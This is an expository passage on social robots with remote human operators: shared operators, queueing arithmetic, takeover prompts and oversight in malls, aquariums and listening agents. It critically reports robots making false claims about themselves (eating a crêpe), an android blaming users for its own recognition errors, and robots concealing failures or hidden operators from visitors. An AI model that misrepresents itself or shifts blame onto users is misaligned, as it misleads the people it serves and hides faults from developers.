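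Asking "Where are you going?" also helps the operator. The visitor already knows the answer, which is likely to be a place, so the list on the screen can be short. The drawback is that the robot's question sets the topic, so a shopper who wants to know whether the pharmacy is still open has to ignore it to ask his own.

### Recommending a crêpe it had not eaten

The mall robot was meant to encourage shopping as well as give directions. Of the 235 people who signed up for tags and later answered a questionnaire, 63 (27%) said they had bought something because of what the robot told them. The participants were volunteers, and Kanda and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of them might have bought the same things without the robot. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the robot increased the mall's sales.

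The study of the coupon robot is a somewhat better test because Shiomi and colleagues compared a coupon display alone with the same display beside a small or a larger robot. The small robot, about 30 cm tall, increased the number of people who printed coupons more than the 120 cm robot did. However, printing a free coupon is a much smaller decision than buying lunch.

Some of the mall robot's recommendations included claims that could not be true, such as a scripted line in which it said it had eaten a crêpe. Many adults would take this as a joke, but it can help a sales pitch, because someone who has tried the food seems to have a reason for recommending it. Small children might believe it. The desk staff whom Satake interviewed tried not to give their own preferences even when visitors asked, and Satake's robot followed the same practice. It could still give useful, true information, such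 as that a restaurant served ramen with tuna soup.

The robot's false claim about the crêpe and its hidden operator are separate problems. A developer wrote the line in advance, so a robot with no operator would have said it too. If the mall had deleted the line, visitors still would not have known that a person was listening and choosing the robot's words. Telling them about the operator would not have made the claim true.

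### A guide that works without an operator

Koike, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) described a mall guide that had no operator in *What Drives You to Interact?*. They placed Sota, a tabletop humanoid 27 cm tall, beside a map in a large mall in Osaka for two days. An online recogniser turned visitors' speech into text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received this text, the earlier conversation and information about the mall. If the visitor was looking for a shop, the model called a navigation function, which showed an animated route on a screen while the robot spoke a prepared sentence. The model composed replies to other remarks itself.

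Software took over all three of the mall operator's roles, with different degrees of success. The speech recogniser replaced her hearing. GPT-4o could connect a request for children's shoes with a shoe shop without a developer writing a rule for it, and could write a sentence about Japanese restaurants that nobody had prepared. But it could give reliable facts about the mall only if they had been supplied to it, whereas an operator could look up a shop that had opened that morning or ask a colleague.

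The greetings and route announcements still came from templates, and the developers had paired about 40 words with gestures. For example, the robot raised a hand if its reply contained "hello". Koike and colleagues used canned answers where the wording hardly needed to vary, and kept the language model for less predictable remarks.

Of the 232 groups that stopped to look, 163 started a conversation, and 110 of those conversations included a failure. In 81, the timing was bad, usually because the visitor and the robot talked over each other. In 52, there were system errors. In 18, the robot gave wrong directions, and in 11, it responded to speech that it had misheard or that was not meant for it. Some conversations had more than one kind of failure.

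In 44 of the conversations with a failure, visitors waited for the robot to stop talking or repeated themselves, and then received a reasonable reply. Together with the 53 conversations that had no failure, this makes 97 of 163, or about 60%. Among the 65 groups that seemed to want directions, 42 (65%) had one of these two outcomes, which is close to the 68.1% success rate of the station robot with an operator on call. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different measures and a reasonable reply is not necessarily a correct one. Even so, the 2025 software seems to have done about as well alone as the station robot did with a person's help.

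The remaining failures were often simple. One man asked for McDonald's three times, each time while Sota was speaking, and then gave up. GPT-4o could have handled the question if the recogniser had picked it up, so a newer language model would not have helped him. An operator with headphones might well have caught the word the first time.

Sota's software could detect only one kind of error, a failure to produce speech. Like the station robot, Sota could not detect wrong directions, and it had no operator to call. A researcher stood nearby to deal with problems. The screen showed the words the recogniser had picked up, so a visitor who saw the wrong shop name could correct it without the extra turn that a spoken confirmation takes.

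The language model could also generate claims about the robot that no developer had written. When a woman asked Sota whether it was lonely, it said it was fine and thanked her for asking. This was milder than the crêpe remark and came up in small talk rather than in a recommendation. But a developer can find and delete a scripted line before the robot is deployed, whereas a generated one must be prevented through instructions to the model or caught as it happens.

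### Noise and the question of who is speaking

A trial at an Osaka aquarium compared an operator with a language model on the same robot. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 277 short tours of the pufferfish tanks. An operator talked with the visitor in 212 tours, and GPT-4o wrote the replies in the other 65. An operator drove the robot in both cases, and the visitors did not know about either arrangement. They rated the operator's tours 6.0 on average and the model's 5.4, on a seven-point scale.

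The model had an advantage in this comparison because the team used it only when the aquarium was fairly quiet, as the speech recogniser could not handle more noise. The operators received higher ratings even though their tours could include noisy periods. They spoke in shorter turns than the model, averaging 4.5 seconds against 8.8, and expressed more empathy. The model's tours did about as well at arousing visitors' interest in the fish.

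The mall operator supplied what the software lacked. With GPT-4o talking, the operator also had to catch what the model made up, a job that did not exist in the mall. She knew about pufferfish and monitored the replies, and if one was wrong she could pause the model and correct it herself. The visitor might already have heard the mistake.

Noise is less of an obstacle in some newer systems. The audio system that Lala and colleagues built for the 2025 Expo also served an android that chatted with visitors without an operator. The android had 513 interactions in six days, during which about 7,300 people entered the pavilion. It had two advantages that a guide in a corridor cannot count on. Visitors sat in fixed places with a microphone between them, and the android invited them to talk one at a time.

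A robot in a corridor or lobby may hear the words correctly without identifying who said them. Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCafé in the Open*, ran a coffee-making robot with a language model in a university building for 12 days and 148 orders. The software treated any speech it accepted as coming from the customer who had placed the order. But customers brought friends, and other people walked past or ordered immediately afterwards. In one of its two modes, the robot answered anything it heard while a person was in view. In the other, a language model used only the words to classify whether a remark was meant for the robot. Neither mode could identify the speaker, and the microphone was off while the robot talked, so nobody could interrupt it.

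The mall operator did much of this even though nobody had listed it among her roles. A person who hears a mother say "Where shall we have lunch?" can usually tell whether she is asking her children or the robot, and selects no answer if she is asking the children. Software has to make that decision explicitly. Koike and colleagues saw Sota fail to distinguish parents' remarks to their children from their remarks to the robot.

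An operator doesn't always solve the problem either. At the Expo, the automatic robot spoke only at the operator's command, so when visitors spoke to it instead of the operator's robot, it stayed silent and the conversation stalled.

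## One operator for several robots

An operator who looks after a single robot costs about as much as a clerk at a desk, and the owner also has to pay for the robot. This can still make sense when the operator lives far away or cannot leave home, but in most other cases it saves money only if one person can serve several robots. That looked possible in the station trial, where the operator was in control for only 25% of the experiment. At that rate, one operator could serve four robots, as long as no two needed help at the same time.

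### Why talking is harder to share than driving

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control at once. Roboticists commonly estimate it by dividing the time a robot works usefully after a command by the time the operator spends on the command. If 10 seconds of instruction keep a robot driving for 50 seconds, the estimate is five robots. This suits driving fairly well, because a robot that arrives while the operator is busy stands still, and usually only time is lost.

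Visitors who have asked a question are less patient. In *Cybernetic Avatar*, a book about a Japanese research programme on remotely operated robots and on-screen characters, Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana (2025) report that people often speak again if they get no answer within two seconds. The robot's late reply can then overlap with what they are saying. Some people wait longer before they give up altogether.

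The operator's hearing is the other limit. She can glance across four video pictures to see which robots are with people, but she can listen closely to only one speaker. Glas, Kanda and colleagues call this job "auditory multitasking" in *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (2012). On-screen transcripts help because she can skim and reread them. However, they come from the speech recogniser, so they are least reliable when recognition has failed and the operator is most needed.

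### How often two robots need the operator at once

*Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2008), presented at the same Amsterdam conference as the station robot, described a system in which one person controlled up to four robots while all of them dealt with people. The operator controlled one robot at a time and monitored the others in the background of the screen. The team also proposed ways to measure the difficulty of the operator's task and a technique to reduce conflicts, in which two robots need her attention at once. They tested the system in laboratory trials based on real-world interactions. The operator could control four robots, but she may not have been able to serve as many visitors well.

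To estimate how common conflicts would be, suppose four robots share an operator and each needs her 25% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot needs help, the chance that none of the other three does is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the chance that she is occupied is about 58%. The station robot needed its operator for 57% of the time that people were interacting with it. If all four robots needed her that often, the chance that she is occupied would be about 92% (1 − 0.43³).

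| Robots sharing one operator | Operator occupied, if each robot needs her 25% of the time | Operator occupied, if each robot needs her 57% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 57% |
| 3 | 44% | 82% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |

Four robots that each need help 25% of the time would take up all of one operator's working time, with no breaks. At 57%, they would need 2.3 operators, so one person could not serve them all however well she planned her time. For the chance of a conflict among the four to fall to 10%, each could need help only about 3.5% of the time.

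The assumption of independence will not always hold. A train brings passengers to every robot in a station at once, and a noisy school party spoils speech recognition for all the robots near it, so conflicts would be more common than the table shows. But the software might be able to stagger the robots' requests, which would make conflicts rarer.

The calculation also leaves out that a robot that has to wait still needs help, so requests pile up. A standard queueing model includes this effect. It assumes that requests arrive at random, takeovers vary randomly in length and no visitor leaves. With four robots at 25%, the chance of finding the operator occupied rises from 58% to 65%, and the average wait is slightly longer than one takeover. If a takeover lasted 81 seconds, as it did at the aquarium, visitors would wait an average of 84 seconds. In practice many would leave, which would shorten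 the queue, but they would not get help.

If two operators shared the four robots and either could answer any call, a robot would find both busy only when at least two of the other three needed help. Under the simple assumption that the robots need help independently, this would happen about 16% of the time, instead of 58% with a single operator. But the owner would save two of the four wages needed for one operator per robot, instead of three.

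### Holding back a question

A robot that follows a script needs an operator mostly to listen after it has asked a question. Software can predict when this will happen and delay the question until the operator is free. For example, one robot in a mall has just asked a woman where she is going, and the operator is listening for her answer. A second robot has greeted a man and would normally ask him the same question. The software makes it introduce itself and mention a weekend event first. Once the operator has selected the woman's destination, the second robot asks its question. The software could also reorder the conversation, for instance by having the robot offer a coupon before giving directions.

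Glas and colleagues use an automated method, which they call "proactive timing control", to coordinate several robots' demands on the operator. Their 2012 article discusses in general terms what sharing an operator requires, covering conversation design, how much each robot does alone, coordination between the robots, and the operator's screen. Designers script each robot's behaviour as a sequence with conditions, so earlier events can determine what the robot does next. The team reports that the four-robot system worked well in simulations and in a laboratory experiment based on real-world interactions.

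Delaying a question moves some of the operator's work into times when she would otherwise be idle, without reducing the total. One operator therefore still can't handle four robots that together need more than one person. Delaying also works only while the robot leads the conversation. If a shopper walks up and asks about children's shoes, the script can't postpone the need for an answer.

Ishiguro and colleagues raise the related objection that in earlier work of this kind, including the 2012 system, designers decided beforehand which part of the conversation a person would handle. They argue that this is a division of labour, whereas a real handover can come at any point. The objection is fair, but the scheduling depends on that fixed division, because software cannot plan for a breakdown it cannot predict.

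Software has more flexibility in scheduling an operator's attention when the robots also move. *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in a shopping arcade where one operator looked after four robots that talked and drove about. The team used a single priority model for both tasks, which distinguished conversation, where the operator had to respond in real time, from navigation, where she did not. A robot that has lost its way can usually wait while the operator answers a shopper at another robot.

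Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013), in *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, found that people tolerated a slower robot better if it entertained them by talking on the way. A robot guiding someone to a shop could therefore slow down and chat until the operator was free. Outside social robotics, *Scheduling and path-planning for operator oversight of multiple robots* (2021) presents a similar method, which plans the robots' routes so that operators can oversee several of them, and tests it in simulation and on real robots.

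### How many robots customers will put up with

Fan-out counts the robots an operator can handle but doesn't measure how well they serve people. An operator might keep six robots busy while half the visitors wait too long for an answer. In *How many social robots can one operator control?*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011) therefore proposed customer satisfaction as an important measure of how well a team of robots and operators performs.

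They modelled the structure of such a team, studied what an operator does while controlling a social robot, and used the models to calculate fan-out. They then simulated the team's performance to check the likely quality of service before installing the robots in a shopping mall for a field trial. *Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team for Social Interactions* (2013), by the same group, added models of how customers interact with robots and how long operations take, and compared techniques for arranging the conversation and assigning tasks to operators.

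This approach is more useful to a manager than a single figure such as four, because it bases the number of robots per operator on the job and the standard of service the owner wants. A mall owner who wants nearly everyone to leave content will need more operators than one who accepts a few annoyed shoppers.

Satisfaction ratings collected at the robot can miss wrong answers, because a shopper who gets a quick, confident answer may not realize it was wrong until she reaches the wrong shop. If an operator with more robots hears less of each conversation, undetected errors could increase without affecting these ratings.

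### Five customers at a time

In 2020, Japan's government-funded Moonshot programme took up the idea of a shared operator on a larger scale. One of its goals is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. Ishiguro leads a project under this goal in which one person would operate many avatars, which are robots or on-screen characters. Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021) set out the plan for conversation in *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*. They point out that remote workers don't need to travel but still serve only one customer at a time.

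Kawahara and colleagues describe what they call an extremely simple scenario, in which one operator could deal with five customers at once if software handled 80% of the dialogue. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no two customers need the operator at the same time. If they needed her independently, a customer who needed help would find her busy with someone else about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Kawahara and colleagues expect the software to keep chatting when no operator is free.

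They tested a first version on attentive listening, in which a person talks about anything they like and the system mostly listens. This task suits a shared operator better than an information desk does, because the software can keep the conversation going without understanding much. It can give short responses such as "un" ("yeah" in Japanese), or repeat a word and ask about it.

Three people at a time talked with the system on separate laptops. Once a minute, the software decided whether the operator should switch to someone else, and it checked three signs of trouble in order of priority:

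1. The speaker had been silent for ten seconds.
2. More than half of the system's responses in the past minute seemed inappropriate.
3. The speaker seemed to have lost interest.

The first sign needs only a program that detects whether someone is speaking. The second and third relied on trained models, which were right in 68.4% and 70.0% of cases. Those figures are modest for yes-or-no judgements, and a false alarm could take the operator away from someone who needed her. In one example from the pilot, the software moved her to a speaker who was getting poor responses and resumed the conversation she had left. The switch happened because the other conversation was going wrong, whether or not the first speaker still needed her.

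The operator's screen gave her ten seconds' notice of each switch and showed the reason for it. It also displayed a transcript of all three conversations with names of people and places highlighted, so that she could catch up quickly. But someone who fell silent just after the software made a decision might have had to wait most of a minute for the next one.

Eighteen university students took part, nine with a shared operator and nine with the software alone. Kawahara and colleagues report that the students with the shared operator gave higher scores for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the groups were small. A picture on the screen showed the students whether the operator or the software was talking.

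The same research group later built systems for parallel job interviews and laboratory tours. Ishiguro and colleagues report that one operator can manage three listening sessions, and that users rate the system's understanding and empathy higher with an operator than without one. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), the software only prompts the operator to take over, and she has to make the switch herself.

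### Two booths and a souvenir

Sakai and colleagues ran their aquarium trial for 13 days in November 2021, with support from the same programme. Its participants were members of the public, and there were many more of them than in Kawahara's pilot. Two booths near the exit each had a pair of small robots, and one operator handled both booths. The robots asked visitors what they had liked and then recommended something from the museum shop. The two women hired as operators had never worked at the aquarium.

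The operator had some freedom over when to step in. After each round of questions, her screen showed three suitable souvenirs. She could choose one and start the takeover, or let the robots ask another round while she finished at the other booth. If she didn't come within a time limit, the robots made the recommendation themselves from a template. Recommendations began after an average of 104 seconds when the operator made them and 203 seconds when the robots did. The questions could therefore fill a wait of well over a minute, and the answers helped with the choice of souvenir. However, visitors found the presentation less natural when the questions had gone on longer.

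On the days with an operator, visitors completed 366 conversations, and she took part in 286 of them (78%). When both booths were occupied, she finished a recommendation at one booth 194 times, and in 148 of those cases (76.3%) she managed to start one at the other booth. The other 46 attempts failed because of technical faults, such as an unstable network, or because she could not start the second recommendation soon enough.

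A takeover lasted 81 seconds and a conversation about six minutes, so each booth needed the operator for roughly 23% of a conversation. The simple calculation for two robots predicts that she would be busy 23% of the time, and she missed 24% of her second recommendations. The close match is partly luck, because network faults caused some of the misses and the extra questions should have prevented some of the conflicts. Still, it suggests that the calculation is a reasonable first guide to a service of this kind.

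In the busiest hour, the two booths held 17 conversations. If the operator had taken over in all of them, she would have been in control for about 23 minutes. She also had to work during the other 37 minutes, watching two booths, following the visitors' answers and choosing the next souvenir. Sakai and colleagues did not measure fatigue, so the trial does not show whether an operator could work like this for a full shift. They say future work should measure it.

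The second robot in each booth made her job easier. She could press a button to make it ask, for example, how much the souvenir cost, and then answer through the first robot. In an hour of video from a busy period, she used these buttons 2.1 times per conversation. Each use led to about ten seconds of talk, so the prompts accounted for nearly half of her 45 seconds with a visitor. Having the next topic supplied may help an operator who switches between strangers all day.

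The team analysed data from 391 of the 708 visitors who took part, leaving out those who stopped early, skipped the questionnaire or filled it in more than once. Visitors who heard the operator's recommendation expressed a stronger desire to buy the souvenir. They were also more willing to recommend the robots to a friend, mainly because fewer gave low scores (p = 0.012). Visitors gave similar answers with and without the operator when asked directly how satisfied they were, how well the robots understood them, how natural the presentation was and how intrusive it felt.

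Sakai and colleagues treat willingness to recommend the robots as evidence of satisfaction, although answers to the direct question about satisfaction did not differ. Two of the six comparisons favoured the operator, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the desire to buy that visitors reported on a form is weaker evidence than sales in the shop would be.

The comparison may also overstate how much the shared operator helped. When she had difficulty managing a conversation, the team switched it to the automatic condition, so the results show her effect only when she arrived in time. An aquarium deciding whether to hire her would want the average over all visitors, including those she could not reach.

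Sakai and colleagues suggest planning larger services with the Erlang C formula, which dates from work on telephone exchanges in 1917. It estimates how many callers must wait, given the number of calls, their length and the number of operators. Call centres face a similar problem, but their callers hear that they are in a queue, while a visitor to a robot with a hidden operator doesn't know there is one.

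### Six robots, two operators and ways to fill the wait

A later trial at the same aquarium had fewer operators per robot. Ishiguro and colleagues describe a month in which six small robots used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to guide visitors, while two operators watched for problems and took over when they saw one. About 90% of the interactions finished without a problem. Suppose all six robots were in use and each conversation independently had a one in ten chance of needing an operator from start to finish. When a robot needed help, both operators would already be busy only about 8% of the time.

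The 90% figure may be too high. Koike's mall guide, which used a newer model, failed in some way in about two-thirds of its conversations. That count included every case of bad timing, whereas the aquarium figure presumably leaves out smaller faults. Two people sharing six robots also cannot listen to everything. Most of the recorded problems at the aquarium had little to do with language, such as visitors speaking too quietly or the robot failing to detect a face and so never starting to talk.

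An operator who joins a conversation partway through has to find out what has happened. The aquarium team used GPT-3 to condense each conversation into a few short lines of dialogue that showed who had answered whom. The operators were less likely to rate these summaries as useless than the raw output of the speech recogniser.

The visitor also needs something to listen to while waiting. Ishiguro and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers delayed the information that clerks needed to answer customers on the telephone. The clerks talked for about half of the delay. They repeated part of the customer's request in 21% of their remarks, used fillers such as "uh" in 19%, and just asked the customer to wait in only 6.3%. Ishiguro and colleagues therefore recommend fillers for gaps of up to five seconds, a recap of the conversation for gaps of up to about ten seconds, and a new topic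 for longer gaps.

This is enough when the operator only has to finish a sentence elsewhere, but it falls far short of the average wait of 84 seconds in the four-robot example. To fill that wait, software that had just failed to hold a conversation would have to hold one on its own for more than a minute. The aquarium's souvenir robots could do this because they had more questions to ask, but a man who wants to know the way to the bus stop will not want to answer unrelated questions first.

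### Several robots without the saving

One operator may also control several robots for reasons other than saving money. *'I am both here and there' Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (2023) studied disabled workers in a café who each controlled two robots at once. They could greet customers through a robot at the entrance and hold longer conversations through another at the table. Several workers shared the same robots, so they had to agree on who was controlling which. The study found that workers took pride in the work and were playful in it, but also had difficulties. Because the robots give people access to a job, such a café could be worthwhile even if it needed as many workers as an ordinary one.

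At the 2025 Expo, the operator also had two robots, but both stood in front of the same visitor. Lala and colleagues had the robots approach together and form a triangle with the visitor. The operator then talked about a casual topic from a fixed list. The second robot supported her in the conversation but did not increase the number of visitors she could serve at once. *Designing robot-to-robot interaction to support early-stage engagement in a teleoperated Robot Avatar* likewise uses talk between robots to engage people early in an encounter. In that paper, the operator spoke through a headset and chose from 13 prepared movements, such as waving and bowing.

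Ishiguro thinks the public may find a widely shared operator unsettling, because people assume that a person can be in only one place at a time. If the same character, with the same operator behind it, appeared in several shops, customers who disliked it might feel that it was watching them everywhere. The programme's technical aims could make the operator harder to notice. A picture showed Kawahara's students when the operator was talking, but Ishiguro and colleagues want people not to notice the switch between software and operator, with the operator's voice converted to match the avatar's.

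## A listening agent that had to prompt its operator

In Kawahara's pilot, software decided when the operator should switch conversations. The same Kyoto laboratory later let the operator decide. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), by Kawai, Lala and colleagues, describes an on-screen character that listens while someone talks about any topic, such as a holiday, and lets an operator speak through it. The team expected a person to recognise a failing conversation better than software could. In the pilot experiments, nearly half of the operators never took over, even when long silences made it seem obvious that the conversation had failed. Users rated the system with an operator no higher than the software alone.

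This job takes more judgment than directing a passenger to the bus stop, because someone chatting to a listening agent hasn't asked for anything. The operator has to notice that the person is losing interest and then think of a remark that will revive the conversation.

### Why the operators held back

Kawai and colleagues offer three explanations. The operators may not have got used to the new task quickly enough. Social norms may have stopped them from interrupting a conversation. Some may have been unable to tell when to take over, though the team had assumed they could. The pilot's results don't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Practice would help with an unfamiliar task, but a well-trained operator might still feel rude interrupting.

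In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to redirect it once per tunnel when it had difficulties. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the reluctance in Kyoto. Redirecting a robot in an empty tunnel interrupts nobody, which lends some support to the explanation about manners, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

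Stepping in early did little good in the tunnels. After a novice intervened, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area than it did alone, and some interventions made it explore less. Among the participants who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as the five experienced operators. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, especially the novices. An operator left to judge can evidently err in either direction, and a clear request from the robot, the remedy the Kyoto team chose, might correct both errors.

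### Four signs of lost interest

The new version displayed a prompt when the software detected any of four things:

- The user had been silent for more than four seconds.
- Two of the user's turns in a row were under 20 characters long.
- The agent had given three stock replies in a row, such as "I see".
- None of the agent's last four replies had expressed a feeling or asked a follow-up question.

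The rule about short turns triggers the prompt when, for example, someone says that he ate pasta carbonara and, after the agent repeats "Carbonara?", adds only that it was fine. Kawai and colleagues reason that people give short answers when the agent hasn't said anything interesting enough to draw them out. But some people are naturally brief and would trigger the prompt however good the conversation was.

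The rules about the agent's replies depend on how it chooses them. It first tries to make a comment with some feeling in it, such as "That's great!". If it can't, it tries to ask a question about a key word, then to repeat the word, and gives a stock reply such as "OK" or "I see" only as a last resort. To limit mistakes, it picks a key word only if the speech recogniser gives that word a high confidence score. A run of stock replies therefore often means that the recogniser is working poorly, and the prompt brings in a person who can hear the words herself.

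A confident mistake, however, makes a prompt less likely. If the recogniser returns "train" for some other word, the agent may ask which train the user took, and the software counts this as a follow-up question. The station's request rules had a similar gap, because a wrong answer looked like a normal one.

The team set the thresholds by testing them on recordings of earlier conversations. The signs appeared in most sessions, but seldom enough that the software would still do most of the talking and the operator's workload would stay reasonable. The team acknowledges that it couldn't tell from the recordings whether a takeover at those moments would have helped, because no operator had taken over in any of them.

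Kawahara and colleagues had used trained models to detect poor replies and boredom. The newer rules are cruder, but the operator can see exactly why the software prompted her. A message that the user has gone quiet also gives her some idea of what to do, which a boredom score alone would not.

### From the prompt to the handback

The operator watches the user on video, listens to the conversation and can read the speech recogniser's transcript. A bar shows how long the user has been silent and turns red when the silence gets too long. A message then prompts her to take over and gives the reason, or two if several rules apply.

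To take over, the operator clicks a microphone button and talks. The software alters her voice to resemble the agent's and moves the agent's lips to match. During the takeover, she can also click a face to make the agent laugh or look happy, sad, angry or surprised. She clicks the microphone again to hand the conversation back to the agent.

When the agent prompted her about a silence, the operator had to respond quickly. The agent asked its own question after five seconds of silence, so she had about one second to speak first. After other prompts, she sometimes had to wait for a suitable moment to speak.

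Voice conversion brought the operator's voice close to the synthetic one, but users could still plainly hear the change. The aquarium robot had avoided this problem because its automatic lines were recordings of people using the same voice changer as its operators. That method suits a robot with a fixed script, but an agent that builds its replies as it goes needs a synthetic voice. Its designers must either convert each operator's voice to match the synthetic one or, as Kawahara and colleagues also suggest, make a synthetic voice to match each operator. A perfect match would make the conversation smoother, but it would also remove the user's only audible sign that a person had started talking.

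### Three seconds at a time

The main experiment divided 60 university students into three groups of 20. One group talked for eight minutes with an operator who spoke through the agent throughout. Another talked with the software alone. The third talked with the software while a different operator was on call. She could take over only when prompted and had to keep her remarks short. The team told the first group that they would be talking with a remote operator, and the third that an operator would be listening and might take over.

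The operator on call took over a median of 4.5 times per session, and as many as 14 times. She spoke for about three seconds each time and an average of 18.5 seconds per session, or about 4% of the eight minutes. The aquarium's souvenir operators talked with a visitor for 45 seconds in a typical takeover. Takeovers as short as hers would make it much easier to share an operator between conversations, although in this experiment she listened to one conversation the whole time.

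Students rated the full-time operator highest for naturalness, satisfaction, timing, empathy and interest. The version with an operator on call averaged higher than the software alone on all five measures, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest. The benefit seems to have come mainly from fewer very low scores. Students who got on well with the software gave similar ratings with or without an operator on call, but some who had only the software gave it very low scores for empathy.

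The students' knowledge of the operator might explain part of this result. The empathy questions were about whether the agent had listened intently and taken the conversation seriously. People who know that someone is listening may be more likely to answer yes, whatever the operator says. Four of the 20 students in the group with an operator on call had no takeover, so the operator could have affected their ratings only in this way. To measure the effect, the team would have needed another group who knew about an operator but never heard from her.

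Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that the takeovers improved the conversation and three disagreed. Eleven thought the number was about right. Ratings were slightly lower in sessions with more takeovers, but the relationship was weak, and Kawai and colleagues conclude that how often takeovers happened had little influence on how people saw the agent. That conclusion is too firm for 20 sessions. The strongest correlation, for enjoyment, was −0.32, with a plausible range of about −0.67 to 0.14. The software also called the operator more often when a conversation was going badly, so a session could get a low rating even if the takeover helped.

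It is also unclear whether the prompts overcame the operators' reluctance. The same person was the operator on call in all 20 sessions, and she knew the aim of the experiment. The pilot operators had to decide for themselves when to act, while she had instructions to act when a message appeared. Her familiarity with the project may have mattered as much as the messages. A fairer test would train new operators the same way and give only some of them the prompts. Kawai and colleagues plan to try operators who are skilled in conversation, but that would not show whether prompts reduce reluctance.

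### Trouble the rules do not cover

The two versions of the system failed at oversight in different ways. Operators who could act whenever they liked did too little, and the operator who needed a prompt could act only on trouble the software had detected. Suppose a student mentions a funeral and the agent mishears and replies "That's great!" The operator hears the mistake at once, but the software treats the reply as a good one because it expresses a feeling, so she has to let it pass unless another rule applies. The station operator missed such errors because he wasn't listening, while the rules of the experiment kept the Kyoto operator from acting on errors she heard.

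Kawahara and co-authors, in a chapter of *Cybernetic Avatar*, describe four levels at which a spoken conversation can break down. The person may not realise that the robot is talking to them. The robot may mishear the words, hear them correctly but misunderstand the intention, or understand the request but be unable to deal with it. The Kyoto rules respond to silence and low speech-recognition confidence, which are signs of trouble at the first two levels. They can detect a misunderstood intention only indirectly, if the user becomes discouraged and says less.

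Language models would improve the replies but make the rules less effective. The Kyoto software could count stock replies because it chose each reply from a known type. A language model can put sympathy and a question into every reply, even an irrelevant one, so the rules about stock replies would hardly ever apply. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025) reports that a robot that used a language model in a hospital's geriatric unit sometimes gave incomplete, irrelevant or incoherent answers, which occasionally led to the same exchange being repeated. A rule that looks for repetition might catch this, but only after the patient had been through the exchange more than once.

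A working service could prompt operators and also let them take over unprompted. The Kyoto study didn't test this, but it seems the obvious combination to try, and the more experienced operators in the tunnel study were more willing to step in without being asked. Operators who are free to step in can still miss mistakes, though. In one of the tunnels, the robot's main mistake was to turn back into a long stretch it had already explored instead of a short new one. Because it kept moving, nothing looked wrong, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it. The robot did better alone in that tunnel than with human help.

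*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sets out a more practical test of human oversight than the EU AI Act's standards. It calls for an interface that suggests possible interventions and lets a person start, complete, end and sometimes revise one quickly and easily. The Kyoto screen did well on starting and ending. It suggested when to intervene and why, but the operator had to think of what to say. Revision is difficult in any spoken system because the operator can't take back a sentence the user has heard, only follow it with a better one.

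### Asking the user to help

*Failures and repairs in human-robot communication*, a 2025 editorial, summarises work by Addlesee and Papaioannou, who found that robots in real settings often can't hear people because they have too few microphones or because material covers the microphones. Designers could fix this fairly easily, without an operator or cleverer software, if they planned for speech from the start.

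Another approach is to get the user to speak more clearly. Uchida, Minato and colleagues (2019), in *Who Is Responsible for a Dialogue Breakdown?*, programmed ERICA, a very human-like android, to divide the blame between itself and the user when it failed to understand. It first apologised for not hearing. Later it asked the user to speak more clearly, and if the trouble continued, it sighed and sounded annoyed, sometimes with itself and sometimes with the user. The researchers reasoned that people who hear an apology feel they owe something in return, so they make more effort next time.

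In a trial with 28 people, those who met this version took more responsibility for the errors than those the android simply asked to repeat themselves. They also thought the android was more irritated, but liked it about as much. The android had to ask again an average of 6.6 times in this group and 8.2 times in the other, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the method may not have changed how people spoke.

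The blame was often misplaced. In one of the team's sample conversations, a man says clearly that he is a pilot. ERICA's script has no reply for this, so the robot asks him to repeat himself. He explains that he flies airplanes, and it replies, "Airplanes? What?" It then remarks that he looks young and asks whether he is a student. An operator who heard him would have known that the script was at fault. A user who accepts the blame has less reason to complain, so the developers are less likely to hear about the problem.

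### Covering the failure with a second robot

A robot can also carry on as if it had understood, but people talking with a single robot may then feel that it is ignoring them. In *Multiple-Robot Conversational Patterns for Concealing Incoherent Responses*, Arimoto, Yoshikawa and Ishiguro (2018) found that people felt less ignored and had less difficulty continuing the conversation when they talked with two robots instead of one. Ishiguro Lab's *CommU Multi-Robots Conversation* describes the aim as a "sense of conversation without voice recognition".

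*Twin-Robot Dialogue System with Robustness against Speech Recognition Failure in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2020) applied this approach in a Japanese nursing home. A robot asks a prepared question, such as whether the resident has ever been abroad. It waits for an answer, says something like "I see", and adds a comment that would fit almost any reply. If the speech recogniser picks up an expected word, the robot uses a more specific comment. If the recogniser picks up a "no" or nothing, a second robot speaks to the first to keep the conversation going.

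The analysis covered conversations with 24 residents, many of whom had dementia. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 78%, which would ruin most conversations. But these lasted almost 13 minutes on average, with a limit of 15, and 17 of the 24 residents said they had noticed nothing strange. Conversations with two robots averaged 14 minutes and those with one robot 11.5. The difference was not statistically significant, though the time limit would have made a difference harder to detect. Most of the success seems to have come from the careful questions and vague comments, which the single robot used too.

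Vague comments may still make people less engaged. Nishio, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Physically Embodied Multiple Conversation Robots on the Elderly*, used a similar system with 40 people aged 65 to 84. Those who talked with physical robots were more engaged when the robots recognised expected answers than when the robots fell back on ambiguous replies. The team couldn't randomly assign people to good or bad recognition, so people who gave unexpected answers may have been less engaged for other reasons.

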